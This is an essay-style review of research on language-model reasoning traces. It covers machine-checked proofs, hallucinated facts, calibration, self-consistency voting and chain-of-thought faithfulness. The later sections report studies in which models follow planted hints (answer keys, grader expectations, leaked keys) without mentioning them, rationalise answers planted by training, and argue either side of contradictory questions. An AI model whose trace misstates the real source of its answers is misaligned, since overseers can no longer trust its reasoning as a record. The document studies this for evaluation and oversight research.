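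No model had stored this proof, since it did not exist, and finding it took no new observation of the world. But Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The report contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof also draws on much of the number theory of the past 50 years. People had already written the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.

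The certification covered four questions: whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. Software can settle most of these, but people have to judge the first, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the formal statement carefully.

Machine checking matters because the proof is so long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separately written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend, and found no errors. A human reader with an independent one-in-a-million chance of misjudging each of these would have about a 23% chance of getting through them all without a mistake. This is Maya's difficulty with long proofs on a far larger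 scale. A program does not get tired or forget earlier steps. It could contain a bug, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages.

### What someone knows who trusts the checker

According to Torres, versions of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it leaves thirteen of the main steps unproved. So almost everyone who now believes the Riemann hypothesis does so without having followed the proof.

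Philosophers began to discuss whether people can know a theorem by relying on a computer after mathematicians used one in 1976 to prove the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Thomas Tymoczko argued that such a proof makes mathematics partly empirical, because people accept it on evidence about how a machine behaved. Burge disagreed in a 1998 lecture on computer proof, arguing that someone who relies on a computer can still know a theorem a priori, that is, with a justification that does not depend on experience. In his view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that is presented as true unless they have reason to doubt it. He held that seeing the result on a screen gives a person access to the message but is not part of her justification for believing it, much as seeing ink on a page is not part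 of the justification for a written proof.

This is plausible for a routine result from a familiar program. It fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because the many proofs announced earlier had all failed, which gave people good reason to doubt this one from the start. Dozens of people compiled the code and several checkers went through it, so the communities that certified the proof did not simply accept the first message that the code was correct. Burge could reply that these checks removed doubts without becoming the grounds for the belief. But for a reader who had those doubts, the checks are a large part of why it is reasonable to believe the theorem, and her knowledge of them is empirical.

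Such a reader can know that the hypothesis is true, whether or not her knowledge is a priori, and she can use it to prove other theorems. But she does not understand why it is true, so she could not adapt the method to another problem or explain which ideas were essential to the proof. A mathematician who works through the argument will gain this understanding, which the checkers could not give her, even though she will end up believing the same theorem.

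### Replacing someone else's word

Reasoning can also improve the grounds for an answer without changing the answer. Suppose a model has learned from a text that 8051 is 83 × 97. If it is asked whether 8051 is prime, its answer of no depends on the text being right. If it then calculates that 80 × 97 is 7760, that 3 × 97 is 291, and that these add up to 8051, it has a proof that doesn't depend on the text. A reader who checks the calculation doesn't have to trust the model either.

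This is an improvement only if the model's answer now depends on the calculation. If the model would have said that 8051 is not prime whatever the calculation showed, the trace provides propositional justification but not doxastic justification. The trace contains good grounds for the answer, but the model's answer still rests on someone else's word. For a well-known theorem, the model may have memorized the proof along with the result and be repeating both, though a reader could still check the proof.

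A model cannot check contingent facts with the same kind of independence. It can check that Pennington died in 1952 by recalling that she was born in October 1872 and died in December at the age of 80. If it learned these facts from different sources, their agreement makes the year more credible. If they all came from one obituary, their agreement shows little more than that the obituary is internally consistent. In either case, the model still relies on what people wrote about her.

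### Whether models reason to explanations

Some philosophers would object that none of this is really reasoning. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then pick the battery as the likelier cause. According to Floridi and colleagues, it gives this answer because people who write about cars mention these causes and often choose one. They argue that the model has not compared the explanations and has no way to check them against the car.

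They consider the objection that models sometimes do better than people on tests of reasoning, and reply that a model may have seen many similar problems in training and that rewording a problem can make the model fail. They accept that larger models can recombine familiar pieces in new ways, including on multi-hop questions, but they describe this as statistical inference.

Balesni and colleagues' models combined two facts they had learned about fictional couples to reach a conclusion that no training text contained. They usually failed when they could not write down the first fact. "Statistical inference" may be an accurate description of the mechanism, but the conclusion is no less well supported, because it followed from the two facts.

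The Riemann proof is harder for Floridi and colleagues to explain. They write that a language model "proves nothing" and does not follow the rules of logic. Several independent checkers have since confirmed that every step of a proof found with Claude follows those rules. The checkers supplied the guarantee and Alpöge much of the direction, as Floridi and colleagues could point out. But a checker can only accept or reject a proof, so someone or something else had to find it.

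Floridi and colleagues' argument is stronger for explanations, because no program can verify that a battery is flat. But a mechanic giving advice by telephone cannot inspect the car either, and may still be reasoning well. One test is whether the answer responds to evidence. If the caller adds that the headlights are bright and the engine turns over normally, a good mechanic will stop blaming the battery, and so should a model. Floridi and colleagues might say that the model has only learned another pattern. They would then be asking for more than sensitivity to evidence, such as an understanding of what a battery is. A model could lack that and still give well-supported answers.

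Floridi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that models tend to explain too much. When the evidence fits several causes equally well, a careful person will ask for more information, but a model often names a cause anyway. They note that models have even invented medical syndromes and cited nonexistent studies to support an explanation.

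## When the reasoning rests on invented facts

Writing down related facts can help a model recall an answer, but those facts come from the same weights as the answer, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in about 200,000 reasoning traces to see whether traces containing false facts were more likely to end in wrong answers.

### Checking the facts in a trace

Gemini 2.5 Flash had written 100 traces for each of the researchers' 2,000 questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already extracted the facts from each trace for the priming experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash then searched the web for evidence about each fact separately. It labeled a fact incorrect if the evidence contradicted it or no evidence turned up, and it could decline to judge an unclear one. The researchers dropped traces that contained no facts and traces with facts that the model could not judge. They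 counted a trace as clean if every fact was correct, and as flawed if at least one was not.

On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of flawed ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high after a clean trace on the first set and about five times as high on the second. Still, most clean traces on SimpleQA-Verified, the harder set, did not lead to a correct answer. A model can write several true statements about Pennington and still get the year of her induction wrong.

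Some of the labels may be wrong. The researchers checked by hand ten facts labeled correct and ten labeled incorrect, and agreed with all 20 labels. But with only ten facts in each group, the error rate for either label could still be as high as 26%. Counting a fact as false when no evidence turns up is a particular problem, because true facts about obscure people are hard to find online. Traces about obscure people would then look flawed more often, and these are also the people models tend to get wrong.

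A trace with more facts is also more likely to include a false one. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being true, a trace with two facts has an 81% chance of having no false ones, and a trace with ten has a 35% chance. Flawed traces may therefore tend to be those in which the model wrote more facts, perhaps because it was struggling.

### Whether hard questions explain the gap

A hard question could produce both false facts and wrong answers without one causing the other. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and flawed traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those that the model always got right or always got wrong. They then plotted each question's accuracy after flawed traces against its accuracy after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1, but the fitted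 slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

Sampling noise could produce slopes like these. When a question's accuracy after clean traces is measured from only ten traces, a high value may be partly luck. Its accuracy after flawed traces comes from different traces, so it will tend to be lower. The reverse happens to questions with unlucky clean traces, and both effects flatten the line. If the true accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100% and false facts made no difference, an ordinary fitted line would have a slope of about 0.83 with ten clean traces per question and about 0.96 with 50. The slopes alone therefore cannot show that false facts matter, unless most points rest on many more than ten traces.

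Another of the researchers' results is better evidence. They calculated how accurate the model would be if one of its traces were chosen at random for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 27.9% for all traces, 30.2% for those that contained facts, and 31.3% for those whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Because these are averages over the same questions, noise does not push them in one direction the way it pushes a slope.

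This suggests that false facts are associated with wrong answers to the same question, but far less strongly than the first comparison implied. On SimpleQA-Verified, requiring correct facts added only 1.1 percentage points. Even if only a fifth of the traces with facts were flawed, the gap between clean and flawed traces would be about 5.5 points, compared with 15 points when all the questions were pooled. Much of the pooled gap probably exists because some questions are harder than others.

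The remaining gap also doesn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model might reach a wrong answer first and then generate false facts to fit it. Choosing traces this way has limited practical use, because anyone who can search the web for every fact in a trace could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using such checks in training to reward models for traces that contain true facts.

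### Whether reasoning produces more false answers

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more or less. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that DeepSeek reported better results on SimpleQA for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated more than the earlier o1.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat questions that a model declines to answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested several models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the results for four of them on 800 SimpleQA questions. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures. For GPT-5, "off" means the lowest setting, which produced almost no reasoning.

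| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | on | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 64% |
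| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 90% |

Reasoning mainly made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer more questions and Qwen3-8B answer fewer. Counting wrong answers therefore makes reasoning look harmful for Gemini 2.5 Flash and very good for Qwen3-8B. But when these two models did answer, they were wrong nearly as often with reasoning as without it. Only GPT-5 was wrong much less often when it answered.

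Turning reasoning on is also different from making it longer. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in 14 models and found that longer reasoning made most of them no more accurate on questions of fact and led several to give more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and 95% of its new mistakes were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided a mistake, it declined to answer.

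When GPT-5-mini had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. One would expect this if the model's weights did not contain the answers.

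Yao and colleagues mostly compared models before and after training to reason, so the weights differed as well as the reasoning. Models that first learned to imitate reasoning traces and then had reinforcement learning got better at factual questions, while those that had only one of these stages usually got worse. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 63.2% to 47.2% when Llama-3.1-8B learned only to imitate R1's traces, and from 45.4% to 15.5% when a small model called MiMo had only reinforcement learning. The researchers found that models trained with only one stage often repeated the same flawed idea in different words, and that reinforcement learning alone could also produce answers that did not match the reasoning. These results show that some ways of training a model to reason make its factual answers less accurate, but reasoning could still help a well-trained model.

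Training may also affect whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the facts. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline, even when a question has no answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models without reasoning are better at recognizing such questions than reasoning models are.

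*PhantomBench* (2026) also found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but letting them reason more did not increase it. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its lowest. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result for the same model, but the two tests used different questions, and in *PhantomBench* the model often reached the length limit at the medium and high settings before it finished reasoning.

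Turning reasoning on therefore usually helps a capable model answer ordinary factual questions, but making it reason for longer often only makes it more likely to guess.

### How a guess becomes a conviction

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how longer reasoning can turn a guess into an answer. At its lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possible years for when someone received an honor, then declined to answer. At its highest setting, it wrote "maybe in 2005," mentioned a list of honorees that it claimed to know of, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

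They also found that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's short traces, but only 17% of the way through its long ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the long traces were more than eight times as long. An answer that first appeared after the same number of words would be less than 6% of the way through a long trace, so the wrong answers came after more words in the long traces. The model also kept repeating these answers, often with invented details, which is stronger evidence.

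### Whether reasoning makes models overconfident

Studies of confidence also disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to state how likely their answers were to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. In 33 of 36 comparisons, reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models without reasoning. On trivia questions, the confidence of Qwen2.5-32B differed from its accuracy by an average of 13 points, compared with 4 points for a version trained on R1's traces. The two models were about equally accurate.

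The paper also reports a large improvement when Qwen3-32B switches from non-reasoning to reasoning mode. But its reasoning-mode figures are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on every measure, so one set may be a copying error.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) studied the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, which can help to identify mistakes. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose from 81% to 92%, but the chance that a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one fell from 80% to 76%. For a version of Llama trained to reason, that chance fell from 72% to 64%. Some of the drop may be a side effect of the higher accuracy. If reasoning corrects the wrong answers that had low probabilities, the wrong answers that remain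 will be those with high probabilities.

Reasoning also changes what these probabilities measure. Once a trace has named 2018 several times, the model is very likely to write 2018 as its answer, whatever the evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the more often an answer appeared in the trace, the higher its probability. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a test in which turning reasoning on changed high probability from a sign that Qwen3-8B was right to a sign that it was wrong.

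Other evidence of overconfidence is narrower. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence rose faster than accuracy as models reasoned for longer, but mainly in small models and on questions designed to mislead them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate how confident climate scientists were in various statements. The researchers did not ask the model how confident it was in its own answers.

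After reasoning, a model can therefore estimate its confidence more sensibly, while the probability it assigns to its answer becomes less useful. Cheng and colleagues found that methods that compare several answers to the same question held up best.

### What agreement among answers shows

The usual way to compare a model's answers, called self-consistency, is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. This assumes that the model's answers will vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

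*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's answers shows that they are correct. It used 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which answered each question 50 times. Agreement was only weakly related to accuracy, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest and most consistent model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Letting a smaller model write out its reasoning made agreement a better guide to accuracy, and its error rate in high-agreement cases fell from 39% to 28%.

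A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if a model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further answers all mean the same thing. Comparing the model's answers with one another cannot reveal such a mistake.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers match each other more often. Althoubi asked two Qwen3 models each question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. If three of a model's four wrong answers were 2019 and the other was 2017, three of the six possible pairs would match, or 50%. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised this percentage for both models on all five sets of questions. Most of these questions were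 about mathematics or science, so the effect may differ when a model recalls isolated facts.

Voting was still useful, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of a model's answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. But when a model that has reasoned is wrong, its answers are less likely to differ, so the mistake is harder to detect by comparing them.

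On factual questions, voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, mostly makes models more cautious. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 15 answers per question. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but most became little or no more accurate. When voting removed one of GPT-5-mini's mistakes on SimpleQA, it replaced the mistake with "I don't know" 74% of the time and with the right answer 26% of the time.

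### Buying the same newspaper twice

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks his memory by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the picture can confirm the time only if the picture is correct, which nothing has tested. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

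Asking a model the same question many times is similar. Suppose a model names 2018 as the year of Pennington's induction in 90 out of 100 attempts. It will probably keep naming 2018 about nine times in ten, and with 10,000 attempts we could measure this tendency very precisely. But whether these answers are good evidence that Pennington joined the Hall in 2018 depends on how the model came to favor that year. If it learned the year from a mistaken article, it would repeat the mistake just as often.

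Real corroboration can be much stronger evidence than repetition. Suppose ten witnesses each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If both answers were equally likely at first and all ten witnesses agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If only one of them answers and repeats herself ten times, the odds are still 7 to 3.

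When a model answers the same question several times, each attempt uses new random numbers, so one answer does not influence the next. But all the answers come from the same weights, so they may not be independent evidence. A stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to make them agree. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes this source of agreement from any further dependence among the answers.

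Buying a second copy of a newspaper can reveal a misprint that affected only the first. Repeated answers can similarly show that 2018 was not just an unlucky draw. If a model gives 20 different years, at least 19 of them are wrong, and the model probably cannot answer the question reliably. If a model has been right on 95% of similar questions where its answers agreed, their agreement is a good reason to believe the answer. But it is a good reason only because of that track record, and Ding's results show how bad the record can be.

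Even a different model may not provide an independent check. Ding found that two of Anthropic's Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT-4.1 more often than chance would explain. This could happen if the models had learned from the same texts, or if any model is prone to choosing certain wrong options.

### Whether remembering can strengthen a belief

Philosophers face a similar problem about memory. Epistemic conservatives hold that a past belief is itself a reason to go on believing. If so, a person who remembers what she already believed seems to have two reasons instead of one. She could become more justified just by remembering, which seems wrong.

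The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes McGrath's point that two sources need not add up to more support, and a reply by Ted Poston. Poston holds that a past belief counts as a reason only when the person has no other evidence on the matter. If remembering is evidence, the past belief adds nothing, so the same support isn't counted twice. McGrath also suggests that if a person still has her original evidence, her past belief may make her justification harder to defeat without making it stronger.

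Poston's reply suggests a sensible way to read a reasoning trace. If a model writes that Pennington joined the Hall in 2018, and later writes that it remembers the year as 2018, the second statement should not count as further support, because it may depend entirely on the first, which is now part of the model's input. McGrath's suggestion fits a different situation, in which a model has learned the date from two separate sources. If one were unreliable, the other would still support the date. The second source would also add support from the start, because it could have disagreed with the first.

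Some of what looks like repetition is real evidence. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a model gave "Cleisthenes" as a possible answer, and its confidence rose after it added that he also created the Council of 500. That fact could help confirm that he was the right Athenian. The model's confidence was highest after it wrote that it didn't think it was mixing up any details. That statement is evidence only if the model usually detects its own mix-ups.

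The encyclopedia also describes the view that remembering is like reading one's own diary. Rereading an entry shows that it wasn't misread, but not that it was true when written. Critics object that this view treats two memories as equally justified even when one was originally based on much better evidence. That seems a fair objection to the view as an account of human memory. But the comparison fits the position of someone reading a model's reasoning trace, who usually can't tell which of the model's recollections came from a better source.

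### True answers from false premises

About a quarter of the answers that followed flawed traces were correct on SimpleQA-Verified, and about a third on EntityQuestions. These answers could still count as knowledge if, as the philosopher Ted Warfield argued in *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005), a conclusion can be knowledge even when it rests on a false premise. In his example, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that he has enough. There are actually 52, because he counted someone twice who had changed seats. His premise is false, but he still seems to know that he has enough handouts.

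Critics such as Martin Montminy reply that the speaker has this knowledge despite his false belief, not because of it. His count also supports the true claim that there are about 53 people, which is all his conclusion needs. Warfield's defenders can point out that the speaker reasoned from the number 53 and may never have thought about the approximate claim. Paulson (2024), in *Epistemic Reasons & Cognitive Self-Monitoring*, tries to reconcile the two sides by treating knowledge as a matter of degree.

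Both sides can agree that the conclusion is safe because the mistake was small and left plenty of room for error. Similarly, a model that is slightly wrong about the year of Pennington's death may still know that she died before Berners-Lee was born, if its dates are usually right to within a few years. If a model made up both dates and happened to get the order right, no nearby truth would support its conclusion, as with the man who mistook a dog for a sheep.

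The same test applies to the list of Nepalese kings. Misspelling the fourth king's name would not change who comes tenth, but leaving him out would.

A false statement can also help a model reach an answer without being a premise. Thinking of the wrong classmate may remind someone of a teacher's name, and the mistake doesn't make the name less reliable. Likewise, if a false statement in a trace only prompted the model to recall a stored answer, the support for that answer comes from the texts in which the model learned it. So to know whether a false statement undermines an answer, we need to know whether the model used it as a premise.

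## Whether a written trace shows where the answer came from

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who hear the same strong evidence that Mr. Mansour is guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both jurors have good reasons for a true belief, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons someone holds it the basing relation.

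A reasoning trace can justify an answer or only accompany it. Suppose a model writes that Pennington died in 1952 and Berners-Lee was born in 1955, then answers that she died before he was born. If the model gave this answer because of the dates, they justify it, and it is likely to be right if they are. If the model would have given the same answer whatever dates it wrote, they only accompany it, as the evidence accompanies Miss Not's belief. The answer is then only as reliable as whatever produced it, which a reader may never see.

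### What it takes to believe for a reason

Something can help to cause a belief without being a reason the belief rests on, which complicates the usual view that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives Alvin Plantinga's example of someone who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. Seeing her helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* similarly separates the reason why a person has a belief, such as a brain lesion, from her own reason for holding it, which might be as poor as a message in a fortune cookie.

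Repeating "Let me think." helped cause the answer 2018 without being evidence for it, just as seeing Sylvia caused the belief about the leg. A related fact that only prompts the model's recall works the same way. So if deleting a trace changes an answer, the trace helped cause that answer, but the answer may still not be based on anything written in it.

Some philosophers deny that a reason has to cause a belief in order to justify it. In their standard case, which comes from Keith Lehrer, a card reading convinces a superstitious lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and sees that it is correct, but only his faith in the cards keeps him believing. Lehrer thought the argument could give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed, and he seems right, because if the cards had pointed to guilt, the lawyer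 would have believed his client was guilty despite the argument. A model that recalls an answer and then writes out a sound derivation of it may be in the lawyer's position.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, mentions an account on which the basis of a belief depends instead on what the person would say if asked to defend it. This account suits language models badly because they can write a defense of almost anything. Bondy also mentions a more useful account, which is roughly that a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Kevin McCain's causal theory, as the encyclopedia describes it, uses a similar test of whether changing the reason, while leaving the other causes alone, changes the belief.

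We could try this on a model by changing 1952 to 1957 in its trace. If its answer depends on the dates, it should now answer that Pennington died after Berners-Lee was born. *Position* (2026) describes a version that changes the question instead. Researchers find the factor that the trace presents as decisive, write a new question that changes it, and check whether the model answers as its earlier reasoning implies.

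Even an answer that passes may not be justified. Turri imagines another juror who reasons from the evidence to Mansour's guilt, but thinks the evidence points to guilt only because of a tea-leaf reading. A model could likewise use good reasons badly, for example by recalling two correct dates and comparing them by a rule that happens to work only in this case.

### Planted hints

Researchers began testing whether traces reveal the causes of answers before current reasoning models existed. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their traces.

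Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a lower range of 1–20% for the same study, perhaps because the rates varied with the type of hint.

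Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, including several that were new in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young treated the hint as the cause and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace cited the hint as a reason for the answer. The table leaves out one kind of hint, which only reordered the options.

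| What the hint claimed | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A hidden answer key lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. The hint about an earlier conversation changed fewer answers than the others in the table, but when a model followed its supposed earlier answer, it usually gave some other reason in its trace.

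People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

The exact rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that this is because the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgment was broader and the model may have changed since. Judging the same traces differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some changes of answer may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since an unsure model may change its answer when the wording of the prompt changes. Omitting the hint from the trace would then be correct.

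*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a network's computation shouldn't be expected to translate neatly into written steps. This is fair for omissions in general, but someone who wants to know where a factual claim came from needs to know if the model took it from a hint attributed to a professor. A trace that presents only an argument from biology is misleading about the claim's source, even if every statement in the argument is true.

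### Opposite questions with the same answer

Ordinary questions contain no planted hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for traces that contradict each other. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films. The questions in each pair differ only in the order of the two things, so the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times.

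In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It placed the river in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it placed them in the same countries but argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart, and wrongly answered no. In a larger sample, it answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times.

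The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much better on one question than on the other and its mistakes matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. The unfaithful share was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. The researchers estimate that about 2% of pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may not mean much. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The results show that a model can write a plausible argument for either of two contradictory claims, though the better models rarely did.

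The Ajay River case can't be explained by the wording of the question affecting which facts the model recalled, because the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. For the typical model, about 18% of unfaithful pairs were like this. In about 52%, only the facts changed, as when a model gave the same film different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models choose such facts to suit their answers, because the facts were right for one question and wrong for the other. But they had selected pairs in which the model did well on one question and badly on the other, so recall that varied with the wording could produce the same pattern without any bias. A better sign of bias is that they could partly detect it in a model's internal activity before the reasoning began.

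If the researchers are right, a model may put a date in its trace because the date fits the answer, in which case the date is not evidence for the answer.

### Answers planted in memory

In these experiments, researchers had to infer from a model's behavior where its answer came from. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead took questions that a model could answer correctly and briefly trained it to give a particular wrong answer to each, so they would know the source of that answer if the model gave it. They then let the model reason.

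One question was where in the cell the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that releases energy from food, takes place. Before the training, a small model called R1-Qwen-7B correctly chose the matrix, the innermost part of the mitochondrion. Afterward, it chose the space between the mitochondrion's two membranes. Its trace included a summary of how cells break down glucose, some doubt about whether the answer was the matrix, a claim that most of the cycle's steps happen between the membranes, and a double-check. A reader would think the model had worked out the answer from what it knew about cells.

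The researchers call this post-hoc explanation, in which the model builds an argument for an answer it has already retrieved. The training may instead have changed what the model recalls about cells, so that it actually reasoned from the false claim about the cycle. Wang and colleagues report that the training had little effect beyond the questions it targeted, which makes this less likely. Either way, the trace does not show that the answer came from a few rounds of training on a single question.

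Reasoning sometimes overcame a planted answer that the model had favored at first. The researchers tracked how strongly a model favored each option as it wrote, and in these cases the correct answer gradually overtook the planted one. Planted answers were less effective in mathematics and logic, in larger models, and in models trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating another model's traces. The largest model they tested had 32 billion weights, so frontier models may be harder to mislead in this way.

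### When a model cannot do without the trace

A model may settle on its answer before it writes the trace, even though the trace comes first in the output. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting traces off after each sentence and asking the model to answer immediately. If the answer stays the same from some cut onward, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest of the trace.

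In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this method with probes that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. For comparison, they had another model read each trace up to a given point and judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On a broad test of knowledge, where most questions mainly require recall, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start of the trace. The model reading the trace could not predict it until much later. On graduate-level science questions that take several steps, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two methods' rates of improvement was 0.417 on the knowledge test and 0.012 on the science questions, where zero means equal rates. The contrast between the tests was smaller for gpt-oss-120b,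 at 0.435 and 0.227.

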